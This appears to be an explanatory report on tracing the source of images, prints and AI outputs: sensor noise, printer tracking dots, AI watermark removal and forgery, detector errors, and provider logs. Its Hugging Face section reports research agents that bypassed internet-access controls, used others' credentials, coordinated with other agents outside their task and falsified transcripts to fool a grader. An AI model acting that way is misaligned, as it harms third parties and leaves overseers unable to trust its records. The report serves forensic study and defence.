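Sensor noise is hard to remove completely. Bruno, Cattaneo and Capasso (2020), in *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks*, filtered 1,140 photographs from 20 Nikon cameras of the same model and still found traces of the original camera. But the photographs showed a test chart under controlled light, chosen to bring out as much sensor noise as possible. Traces in a dim snapshot would probably be harder to find.

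An AI image's watermark can survive ordinary sharing without being able to survive deliberate removal. Google's SynthID watermark survived when people took screenshots of a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The 98% detection rate in the hardest SynthID-O test was also measured after alterations such as cropping and compression, not after an attack designed to defeat the watermark.

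Wang, Sun and colleagues write that when a watermark is added to a finished picture through pixel changes too small to see, an attacker can easily remove it by having another model regenerate the picture. SynthID is a watermark of this kind, though it may resist removal better than the academic ones. Text watermarks can be even weaker, as the effect of rewording on OpenAI's textGrain showed.

Some image watermarks resist removal well but are easy to forge. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) compares several under both kinds of attack. Gaussian Shading resisted removal but not forgery, and Stable Signature did the opposite. The paper's own watermark scored 99% under removal and 96.3% under forgery, so one watermark can resist both, at least against the attacks in that test.

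Removing a watermark may also leave evidence. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examines five published removal attacks and distinguishes defeating a watermark from doing so without leaving a forensic trace. An examiner who found such a trace would have reason to think somebody had tried to hide the picture's origin, but still wouldn't know what it was.

### Planting a mark on someone else's work

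The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) distinguishes removal, which erases the source's identity, from forgery, which impersonates a legitimate source. Printer dots offer little protection against forgery. Xerox's DocuColor code has no secret key, and its parity dots only catch reading mistakes, so a false serial number with the right parity would look as valid as a real one. An examiner with the suspected printer should therefore also check intrinsic traces, such as the banding that the Purdue team studied.

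Forgers can plant sensor noise too. Bruno and colleagues added patterns from other cameras to their filtered photographs and counted a forgery as successful if the best match was the camera whose pattern they had added. For the 20 Nikons, the paper reports a success rate of 92% in its table and over 99% in its text.

Forgery succeeded much less often in a smaller test with four different phones, because the phones' sensors had different resolutions and the planted patterns did not line up properly. The table gives a success rate of 29%, but this seems to include 200 pictures that got their own phone's pattern back. Without those, the rate is about 5%, as the text reports.

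Even in the successful Nikon forgeries, the second-best match was almost always the camera that had taken the photograph. An examiner would miss this if they tested only the framed person's camera, or if they could not find the real one, perhaps because the forger had destroyed it.

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen devised the triangle test in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* for cases where someone copies one camera's noise pattern into a picture from another. In their example, Eve wants to frame Alice, so she estimates the pattern of Alice's camera from photographs Alice has posted online and adds it to a picture from another camera. The usual test then wrongly matches the picture to Alice's camera.

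However, Eve's estimate is an average, so along with the PRNU it keeps a little of the random noise from every photograph that went into it. The forged picture therefore resembles those photographs more closely than a genuine picture from the same camera would.

To find the excess, Alice first makes a clean reference pattern from new photographs. For each old photograph that Eve might have used, the test predicts how strongly its noise should correlate with the noise in the disputed picture:

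expected correlation = ρ(old photograph, camera) × ρ(disputed picture, camera) × μ ÷ *q*²

Each ρ is one picture's correlation with Alice's clean pattern. The factor μ adjusts for the content of the two pictures, and *q* is the quality of the clean pattern, where 1 is perfect. If the correlations are 0.10 and 0.08, μ is 1 and *q* is 0.8, the expected correlation between the two pictures is 0.0125. A measured correlation of 0.03 would mean that they probably share something besides PRNU.

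Correlations vary, so Alice also has to measure how far they differ from the prediction for photographs Eve did not use. Goljan and colleagues measured this with 669 such photographs. If several of Alice's public photographs have correlations clearly above the prediction, she can name the ones Eve used, which is a much better defence than insisting that the match is wrong.

The test gets weaker as Eve uses more photographs, because each one contributes less to the average. Goljan and colleagues found that the gap between used and innocent photographs narrowed as the number of stolen photographs rose from 20 to 100. The test also did worse on a picture that was more than a quarter overexposed. If Alice has none of the photographs Eve used, the test can still work, but only if she has two forgeries with the same planted pattern to compare.

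The test also has to remove patterns that cameras share, and the false matches on recent phones suggest that the paper's methods for doing so may no longer be enough.

### Forged AI watermarks

A forger may need only one marked image. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of forgery against watermarks embedded in the random numbers an image generator starts from. One transfers the mark to an existing picture, such as a real photograph, and the other generates a new picture that carries the same mark. Neither requires the provider's secret key.

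The table compares the paper's own defence, Tripwire-WM, with an earlier one, SemBind. It gives the highest share of forgeries that each defence accepted as genuine when the forger had a copy of the provider's model.

| Defence | Mark transferred to an existing picture | New picture with an old mark |
|---|---|---|
| SemBind | 55.0% | 46.2% |
| Tripwire-WM | 0% | 1.8% |

Tripwire-WM also accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images, at a false positive rate of one in a million. It hides a coded summary of the picture's content alongside the watermark. If a forger copies the mark to a different picture, the summary goes with it and doesn't match the new content, so the detector can report a forgery. SemBind treats a forgery it rejects as an ordinary unmarked image, so the provider never learns of the attempted forgery.

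When a provider flags a forgery, it also learns which image the forger copied the mark from. That could help an investigation, but the account behind that image may belong to someone who only posted a picture online. If a watermark carried an account number, a copied mark would point to that innocent customer.

MetaSeal ties the mark to the content with a digital signature. Its software summarises what the picture shows, signs the summary with a private key, turns the signature into a pattern like a QR code, and hides that pattern in the picture. Anyone with the public key can extract the pattern and check the signature. A forger can copy the pattern into another picture, but the signed summary won't match what that picture shows.

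MetaSeal's signature check also avoids a weakness of neural-network detectors. A forger can sometimes alter an unmarked picture very slightly so that such a detector wrongly finds a mark.

MetaSeal sacrifices some robustness because its software must recover every bit of the signature. Zhou and colleagues say that it withstands harmless changes such as compression only "to a certain extent". They also describe a more general trade-off, in which a watermark that accepts more altered versions of a picture is easier to forge. They would give up some resistance to removal for better protection against forgery.

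A summary that survives compression also has to ignore small changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers have made visibly different pictures produce the same perceptual hash, a summary meant to stay stable when a picture is slightly altered. MetaSeal summarises the picture's meaning instead, but its reliability still depends on how much a forger can alter the picture without changing the summary.

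These forgery rates are for academic watermarks, and no equivalent public figure exists for SynthID. Google keeps its encoder and keys secret, which should make forgery harder, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

### The detector errors of 2026

A detector can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with anything. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. An earlier photograph of the same scene, posted by the homeland security secretary, showed Levy Armstrong composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* describes what happened when its reporters asked Google's Gemini assistant to check the White House picture for SynthID.

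Gemini first reported that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the picture, and The Intercept published a story saying so. When the reporters asked again, Gemini did not mention SynthID and called the picture an authentic photograph. When they asked a third time, it said that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The second answer looks like an interface fault. The reporters had asked for a SynthID check, but the chatbot gave an opinion without citing a check. It described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fitted the other photograph. When Google introduced SynthID checks in Gemini, it said in an announcement quoted by Gizmodo that the assistant would look for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning". A user could easily mistake that reasoning for the detector's result.

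The contradiction between the first and third answers is harder to explain. The detector may have found a mark that wasn't there or missed one that was, or Gemini may have misreported a correct result. Google said it could not reproduce the first answer and asked for the exact prompt, which the reporters had not kept. It never explained the discrepancy. The White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored, but that doesn't show whether anyone used Google's AI to do it.

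The fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in July was clearly in the interface. Schenk, in *Warning*, describes uploading real and AI-generated files to Gemini in four separate chats. In each chat, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second. A real photograph could therefore get a false positive because of the file before it, even if the watermark detector worked perfectly. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

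That fault does not obviously explain The Intercept's results. In the first test, Gemini flagged two of the three files the reporters uploaded but described the third as apparently original, so it was not just repeating one answer.

The standalone checker that Kohli announced on 7 October lets people avoid the chatbot. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests it accepted that something needed correcting.

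The denials alone do not prove that all five results were false positives, because a politician may not know how an assistant edited a photograph. Five cases also do not give an error rate. A public tool that checks millions of unmarked files would produce thousands of false matches at the 0.1% false positive rate in Google's tests of SynthID-O, and some would involve politicians.

These cases also show why investigators should keep the original file, the exact prompt and the detector's output. If they use a chatbot, they should start a new chat for each file, as Schenk recommended before the fix. They should also repeat the check with a standalone detector. If the two disagree, they should not treat the chatbot's answer as a watermark result.

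### How far each result changes the odds

A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 30% of fake pictures carry a mark that the detector is designed to find, and it finds 98% of those marks and falsely reports one in 0.1% of real photographs. It will then find nothing in about 71% of fakes and 99.9% of real photographs. If an investigator starts with even odds that a picture is fake, "not detected" lowers the probability only from 50% to about 41%.

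A genuine mark is much stronger evidence, but only that a tool from that provider generated or processed the file. John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party (SNP), shared a photograph of a party event with garbled writing on the signs. The party told Full Fact that someone had edited the picture to make a billboard clearer and that the people in it were "100% real", but did not specifically say whether the editor had used AI (*SNP edited image sows confusion online*). If the editor did use AI, a detector would be right to flag the photograph, but anyone who concluded from this that the event was invented would be wrong.

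Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph may not need to forge a watermark, because a trivial edit with an AI tool could add a genuine one. The mark would not show who made the edit or whether they meant to deceive anyone.

Removal and forgery have very different effects on how much a match proves. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A match multiplies the odds that the suspected source made or edited the picture by 990. If people remove half of all marks, the true positive rate falls to about 50%, but a match still multiplies the odds by about 500.

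Even if nobody removes marks, someone may plant this source's mark on a picture it did not make. If the chance of that is 5%, the chance of a match with the wrong source rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%, and a match multiplies the odds that this source made the picture by only about 19. The detector's measured false positive rate would not include this risk, because it comes from tests on images that nobody has tried to forge.

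Zhou and colleagues consider forgery a more serious threat to AI companies and artists than removal, because removal only hides the source while forgery can get the wrong one blamed. Forgery is also worse for individuals, since removing the watermark from the councillor's picture might let its maker escape, but adding another customer's watermark could lead the police to investigate that customer.

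The risk of forgery also depends on what the forger could gain. A forger has little reason to plant a mark on a random meme, but a strong reason if the mark could end a rival's career. Before accusing anyone based on a mark, an investigator therefore needs to ask who could have copied it and who would benefit.

A provider that kept the original output, or a compact summary of it, may be able to clear a customer who has been framed. If it kept neither, the customer may have no evidence like the photographs Alice used to prove the forgery.

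## What has identified the source in real cases?

Marks alone have seldom identified a person. In the best-documented printer and AI cases, they pointed to a machine or a company, and investigators needed records or an admission to identify the person.

### Fake train tickets in the Netherlands

In October 2004, Dutch railway police were investigating a gang suspected of counterfeiting tickets on a large scale. *Police can now trace printed materials* (John, 2005) reproduces a news report on the inquiry. The police had found a number on the fake tickets and knew exactly which printer had produced them. Two officers asked a Dutch distributor who had bought it. The distributor's records showed only the batch in which the printer had arrived, so the officers left with sales details for about a hundred machines, without the buyer's name.

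The code had identified a single printer, but the sales records left a hundred possible buyers. Another seller's records might have shown where the printer went. According to OUT-LAW's *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked*, a spokesperson for the online retailer dabs.com said it tracked its stock by serial number and could have traced a printer's delivery address.

Anonymous sources gave the details of the ticket inquiry while it was still running. A police spokesman confirmed only that the method had "proven to be successful in the past", as EDRi's *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004) also reported. The case is therefore good evidence that the police used the dots, but not that they caught anyone by doing so.

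### Reality Winner and the print audit

In 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor at a US government agency, sent a classified report to The Intercept. After Winner's arrest, journalists and security experts suggested that tracking dots on the published pages had revealed the source.

The FBI's stated case rested on other evidence. Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, recounts that the news outlet contacted the agency on 30 May and gave it a copy of the report. The pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. It then searched their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged email with the outlet. On 3 June, Winner admitted to Garrick, an FBI agent, that she had printed the report and mailed it.

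The audit of print jobs contributed most to the identification, because it reduced the suspects to six. The email was weaker evidence, since the leaked pages had gone by post. If one employee in 50 had written to the outlet for an innocent reason, the chance that at least one of five innocent people had done so would be about 10%. The admission removed most of the remaining doubt.

The affidavit does not mention dots, but it states that it leaves out some of what Garrick knew, so the agency may have read them. The security researcher Robert Graham decoded the dots from the published copy and got a print time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017, which matches the date in the affidavit. With a time that precise, the agency could probably have identified the right print job among the six without searching anyone's email.

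### Pokémon cards from the wrong decade

Printer tracking dots were decisive in a case that didn't require identifying a person. In 2024, auction houses sold hundreds of Pokémon cards as prototypes from the game's development in the 1990s. Some sold for more than $200,000, according to Kotaku's *Vintage Pokémon Card Collecting World Rocked By A Possible Flood Of Fakes*. CGC, which authenticates and grades cards, had certified them by comparing them with examples verified by Takumi Akabane, one of the game's original creators.

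On 26 January 2025, a collector who posts as pfm and owned some of the cards reported in *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024* that many had dots in the DocuColor format. In the column for the year, the dots worth 16 and 8 were present, which gives 24, meaning 2024. The same printer serial number recurred on many cards, including one that Akabane had signed in front of a CGC witness. Anyone could check this from auction photographs that were sharp enough.

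A printer's clock can be wrong, but an error of nearly 30 years is hard to believe. Someone could also have forged the dots, but pfm had a strong reason to hope the cards were genuine and expected to lose thousands of dollars.

The results did not show that every card was forged. pfm dated a few to 1996 and could not date some black-and-white ones because they had no dots. Another group had a different pattern, which suggested a printer made around 2016. CGC recalled more than 1,500 cards, according to cllct's *CGC recalls more than 1,500 Pokémon cards amid forgery investigation*. PokéBeach's *Famous Pikachu Illustrator and Pikachu Trophy Card Sheets that Recently Sold* reports that the serial number later connected the cards to a sheet of supposed Pikachu trophy cards.

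The date alone showed that a card was not a 1990s prototype, so nobody had to trace the printer's owner. Kotaku's report did not establish who had printed the cards or whether Akabane had known.

### How an AI provider searches its logs

For AI outputs, the provider's log is the equivalent of the agency's print records. How the provider can search it depends on what the investigator has.

If the company has the original image file, it can calculate the file's hash and search its log for a match. A screenshot will have a different hash, so the company has to compare compact summaries of the pictures instead. For text, it can search for an unusual phrase, though a user may have reworded the output before sending it.

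Knowing when an image was generated makes these searches much more reliable. Suppose a company generates 100 million images a day, and its method of comparing summaries falsely matches one image in a million. A search through a year of images would produce about 36,500 false matches. If metadata on the councillor's picture narrows the time to five seconds, the company has to check only about 5,800 images, and the chance of a false match falls to about 0.6%.

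If the investigator already suspects someone, the company can start by searching everything generated from that person's account. This is a much smaller search, but it will miss the output if the suspect used a second account.

A credential, such as a password or an access token, can be the best search term. Customers' software sends the provider a key with each request, and that key identifies an account. An agent may also handle credentials it has taken from a victim, and these can appear in its prompts and outputs. A long random token is very unlikely to appear in two unrelated sessions by chance, but if its owner accidentally published it, several attackers may have found it.

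The provider and the victim may record different network addresses, so investigators need to compare them carefully. The provider sees where its customer connected from, while the victim sees where the attack came from. The two match if the agent's tools run on the customer's computer. If the tools run in the provider's data centre, the victim sees one of the provider's addresses. An attacker can also send the traffic through someone else's machine, as in Lin's example of the 84-year-old woman's computer.

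A victim may be able to help by supplying text from its own server. When an agent reads a file or an error message, its software usually sends that text to the model in the next prompt. A distinctive file name could therefore appear in both the victim's log and the provider's. No search will work if the provider has already deleted the entry.

### Whose agents attacked Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and used AI to reconstruct the attack within hours, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a company's hosted model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

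OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer. According to its technical report, it wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can hack software, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found that the agents had been storing files in someone else's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, they found credentials for Hugging Face among those files.

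OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. This match alone was not proof, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where anyone else could have found them too. OpenAI's report says only that the match made a connection possible. But Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of an OpenAI server, and the three matches together made coincidence unlikely.

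OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face dated the attack to 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The companies made the connection about a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Finding the source could easily have taken longer. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which, according to the technical report, played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, its staff might not have found the stored credentials when they did.

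OpenAI was also, unusually, both the provider and the user. It could inspect its own research systems without a court order and didn't need to identify anyone else's account. If a paying customer had run the agents, OpenAI would have had to find that customer among millions, probably starting from whatever information Hugging Face could supply.

### Which agents did it, and who told them to?

Knowing the company was not enough to identify which agents had taken part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many shared one credential for the internal server where they fetched software, so a request made with that credential could have come from any agent that shared it. OpenAI had begun removing the credential from new research jobs on 5 and 6 July, before the attack, for security reasons.

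METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, therefore had to work from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

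The agents' instructions were to solve hacking exercises using one specified weakness in each. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. Many agents then took on tasks from other agents. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. An investigator trying to find out who ordered an action may therefore find another AI agent, and have to follow a chain of messages back to a person who wanted something quite different.

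The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy, either. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts, and some looked for ways to falsify them. METR found that agents had made one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot. METR found no agent that had deleted entries afterwards, but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

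Investigators should therefore check a provider's log against the victim's, which the agent would have to falsify separately. METR's own analysis also had a reliability problem, because it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. METR did not examine how OpenAI had connected its agents with Hugging Face, so that part of the account comes from OpenAI.

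### Finding the company but not the customer

A fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support appeared on X on 7 July 2026. By the next day, the fact-checking site Snopes had found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Headlines credited Google's watermark, but a picture with that watermark does not necessarily come from Google's generator. OpenAI's checking tool found that this one came from OpenAI, according to Payne's *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (2026).

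The watermark was enough for the fact-checkers to debunk the picture, but neither check identified who had made it. The X account in Payne's report posted the picture, but its owner may not have generated it. OpenAI might have been able to find the account used to generate it by searching its logs.

Identifying the source required the right checker. In a small test by eWeek's reporter, Google's Gemini assistant missed an image from ChatGPT, while OpenAI's tool recognised a ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. Snopes' *Fauci rumors, spotting AI images and more* advises readers not to rely on SynthID alone.

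After one fake had been identified, people on X claimed on 12 July that a newly released photograph of McConnell was AI-generated or three years old. In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) reports that several forensic experts found no evidence of AI generation. They had nothing as simple as a positive watermark result to show people who doubted the photograph.

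Investigators got further in an earlier case because they could trace the telephone call as well as the recording. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a faked voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop, a voice-security company, compared the audio with the output of more than 100 speech generators and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced it. Within a week of the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

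Meanwhile, the state's attorney general used phone companies' records to trace the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation. In late February, a magician named Paul Carpenter told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid for the recording, and Kramer then admitted commissioning it. The audio analysis identified the generator's maker and the phone records identified the company that placed the calls, but the public learned of Kramer from a witness.

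### When the provider notices first

A provider can also discover misuse in its own records before any victim complains. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that in mid-September it had noticed suspicious activity, which turned out to be someone using its coding tool, Claude Code, to help break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the activity, banned the accounts it found and notified victims.

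The logs could show what the accounts had asked Claude to do, but not necessarily who was behind them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the operator was a Chinese state-sponsored group. It published little of its evidence, so outsiders could not check that conclusion the way collectors could check the Pokémon cards.

One provider's logs may also cover only part of an attack. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes one operator who used two AI platforms against nine government targets over about seven weeks. Gambit Security, which disclosed the campaign in February 2026, had recovered the attacker's own materials. Those materials may show more of the attack than either AI company's logs could.

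### What each investigation had to work with

Seven well-known cases are useful for comparing the evidence behind each result, but they cannot show how often any method succeeds, because failed investigations rarely make the news.

| Case | Trace or mark | Log or other records | Other evidence | Time taken | Link reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch train tickets, 2004 | Printer code | Distributor's sales records | None reported | Not reported | One printer, no buyer |
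| Reality Winner, 2017 | None cited | Print audit and email | Creased pages, admission | 4 days from the agency seeing the copy | A person |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Traces in the audio | ElevenLabs account and phone records | Witness, admission | About 5 weeks | The person who commissioned it |
| Pokémon cards, 2025 | Tracking dots | None | Comparison of cards | Months after the first sales | One printer and a date |
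| Campaign reported by Anthropic, 2025 | None reported | Provider log | Largely unpublished | About 10 days | Accounts, and a suspected state group |
| McConnell picture, 2026 | SynthID | None | Visible flaws | About a day | OpenAI's tools |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | None | Both companies' records | Matching credentials, account and server name | 4 days from disclosure | OpenAI and its models |

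A public watermark checker gave the quickest result, but it was also used on the easiest question. Both cases in which an individual was publicly named ended in an admission, so neither tested whether records alone could prove who was typing.

### Would identifiers for AI agents help?

Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions but nothing that identified the company to call. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, partly so that investigators know whom to contact after an incident.

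Such a system could work like a car's number plate. The provider's software would attach a random session number to every request the agent made to another website, and sign it in the same way as image metadata. The website would check the signature and store the number. If something went wrong, the website could send the number to the provider, which would be the only one able to match it to an account.

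In 2025, OpenAI began signing the web requests of ChatGPT's agent so that websites can confirm they come from OpenAI. The signature identifies the provider, but a website also needs a session number to report one agent out of millions.

The shared credential in OpenAI's research systems shows why each session needs its own number. The agents invented names for themselves, such as PHASEONE10841, and METR could use these names to track who had said what. But nothing stops an agent from posting under another's name. A signature would prevent that, as long as the agent could not obtain the signing key.

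But identifiers would probably not have revealed the culprit at Hugging Face. The agents bypassed the controls on their internet access, used other people's credentials and sent some traffic through a third party's account. An agent that can do this can also avoid the software that adds its identifier. A relay might also remove the identifier or replace it with an innocent customer's.

Identifiers would be more useful for agents that cause harm while using their normal tools, for example by placing thousands of false orders on a shop's website. Websites could also restrict what agents without identifiers may do, such as opening accounts or uploading files. That would give honest operators a reason to adopt identifiers, but websites would have to distinguish an unidentified agent from a person or an ordinary script.

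### When no provider has a log

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can easily leave out both the identifier and the watermark, and no provider has a log to search.

Hugging Face analysed an attack using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running GLM-5.2 locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company. An attacker who ran the model privately would get the same confidentiality.

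Recognising the model would not help much in such a case, so the investigator would need other evidence. If the maker of the councillor's picture used a rented computer, the rental company may have payment details and the hours of use, even if it never saw the prompt. The site where the picture first appeared may have the poster's network address. Some popular programs for running image generators also save the prompt and settings inside each picture, so the original file could contain them even if the maker didn't intend it to.

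If police already have a suspect, they can search the suspect's computer for the picture, earlier versions of it or the prompt. Finding these would be stronger evidence than any match to a public model, but police need some other reason to suspect that person first.

The same applies to an attack by privately run agents. Credentials, a storage account and a server name connected OpenAI with Hugging Face, and a private attacker could leave the same kinds of evidence. But OpenAI had the matching files and contacted the victim. A criminal would have no reason to come forward, so investigators would have to find those files through the storage company or by seizing the attacker's computer.

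## What objections did printer dots and camera forensics meet, and what rules governed them?

Manufacturers added tracking dots for years before most printer owners heard of them, and many objections concerned that secrecy. PRNU, by contrast, was published research from the start. Examiners usually applied it to a particular photograph and camera, and a defendant could challenge the result in court.

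### The fear of copied banknotes

Copier companies had helped investigators before they added tracking dots. In 1971, activists raided an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of its files to newspapers. Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper* recounts that Xerox identified the copier as its model 660 and gave the FBI a list of customers who leased one, but refused to help further. More than 200 agents worked on the case, and the FBI never prosecuted anyone for the raid.

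The dots were a response to counterfeiting. The National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports* repeats a 1985 warning that good colour copiers would soon be widely available and could seriously damage confidence in US currency. Peter Crean, a senior researcher at Xerox, later said the company developed its dot code at about that time to calm officials' fears of forgery, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017).

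In January 1993, the central banks of the G-10 countries and Europe's banknote printers formed Special Study Group 2. Its chairman, Armand (1995), described three technologies in a letter to Alan Greenspan, head of the US Federal Reserve. Two would make a copier recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. The third, already in operation, let police trace a counterfeit to the copier that made it.

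According to Armand's summary, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, developed the tracing system "voluntarily". But governments might one day need to ban imports of copiers without adequate protection against counterfeiting, according to the same summary. Anzuoni cites industry insiders who said US officials had made clear that untraceable machines could be hard to sell in the US, and reports that Japan's government was the first to require the codes. If Anzuoni's account is right, "voluntarily" may only mean that the manufacturers acted before anyone forced them to.

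According to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on official papers, each manufacturer sent the JBMA a yearly list of its codes. The JBMA gave police and central banks a program, BITMAP, that read the dots on a scanned counterfeit and apparently identified only the manufacturer. Investigators then asked that company's designated contact to identify the machine.

The JBMA also drafted rules for access to the program. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997), which prints US banknotes, forwarded the draft rules to the Secret Service. Only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could order a copy. The JBMA would check who was asking and keep a register of every copy. Recipients had to promise to keep the details confidential and the software out of criminal hands.

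According to the draft, the software was for tracing counterfeits in criminal investigations, but the promise did not limit recipients to tracing counterfeits. Each country could also decide whether to pass the software on, and the JBMA accepted no responsibility for the consequences. The 1998 *Distribution list of the Tracing System* includes the central banks of Germany and Mexico, South Korea's national police and Morocco's royal gendarmerie.

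### How the public found out

In October 2004, the press report on the fake Dutch train tickets revealed that police were using the codes. EDRi reported in *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005) that Dutch members of parliament asked the economics minister to publish a list of the manufacturers involved and explain the secrecy, and that the minister agreed manufacturers should inform their customers but did not require them to. In Germany, privacy campaigners gave Canon a satirical prize for hiding a device number in every colour copy (Rosengart, 2004, in *Technology*).

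PC World published Crean's account of the Xerox code that November. A counterfeiting specialist at the Secret Service told the magazine that the agency used the dots only when investigating a crime. OUT-LAW reported in 2005 that the agency had acknowledged the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers, including Xerox and Canon. Epson told OUT-LAW that it was cooperating with the authorities against counterfeiting but could not discuss the measures.

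Xerox had already told some customers about the codes, though not prominently. In its German information sheet for the DocuColor 5252, Xerox said that every copy carried a normally invisible code identifying the machine, and that numerous governments had demanded this. EFF (2005) quoted the sheet in a records request it sent to the Secret Service on 27 July 2005. EFF asked which companies had agreed to take part, what the government had offered them, and whether anyone had used the codes to trace letters or pamphlets.

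Two years later the request was "mired in bureaucracy", according to EFF's *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007). EFF sent requests to ten federal agencies in all. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released papers including Armand's letter and the JBMA's draft rules. Many of the other items in the *List of Documents Produced to EFF FOIA Request* concern software that recognises banknotes rather than tracking dots.

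### Did every major manufacturer agree?

EFF says that some of the papers "suggested" a secret agreement between governments and all major makers of colour laser printers, but adds that "we still don't know if this is correct". Some later accounts leave out that caution. Anzuoni, for example, writes that every colour laser printer in the world marks its pages.

The papers are good evidence that central banks and copier manufacturers had a working arrangement in the 1990s. Minutes of a Special Study Group 2 meeting (Bank for International Settlements, 1998) record a reminder to central banks to report any trouble getting information from individual copier manufacturers. The group evidently expected manufacturers to help, but thought some might not. Stone (1998) writes in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* that manufacturers would continue to identify specific copiers free of charge.

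However, the signed memorandum that Stone describes covers the banknote detectors in new colour copiers, and Stone mentions no equivalent for the tracing system. The papers also concern copiers, and a company that made only printers might not have belonged to the JBMA. *Tracking dots in printers* says that Lexmark reportedly joined in 2008.

None of the Samsung or Oki printers that EFF tested produced visible yellow dots. This doesn't settle the question either, because those companies may have stayed out of the arrangement or used some other mark.

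### The case for the dots

The Secret Service mainly argued that colour copying had changed counterfeiting. Bray's *Privacy worries?* reports a Secret Service spokesman as saying that copiers and printers produced 56% of counterfeit currency, up from 1% ten years earlier. Forgers no longer needed a printing press or a skilled engraver, so police had lost some of their usual ways of finding them.

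Tracing did help in some investigations. Shell (1999), in *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies*, describes a Canadian case in which police seized bundles of fake $5 and $20 notes from a house. Canon's code linked the notes directly to a suspected copier. The copier's transfer drum also held traces of a banknote image, so the examiner did not have to rely on the code alone. Stone reports that the system had helped several police forces solve crimes or convict counterfeiters.

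These accounts do not show how many cases depended on the dots, or how many forgers the dots deterred. The rise from 1% to 56% happened while the tracing system was operating. It might have been steeper without the dots, but the figure shows only that the problem grew, not that the dots helped. It may also include notes made on inkjet printers, which probably carried no dots.

Supporters also argued that the dots were used narrowly. Xerox told EFF that it considered each Secret Service request separately and identified machines only for suspected counterfeit currency, never for pamphlets or letters. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that the Secret Service described the dots as "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting.

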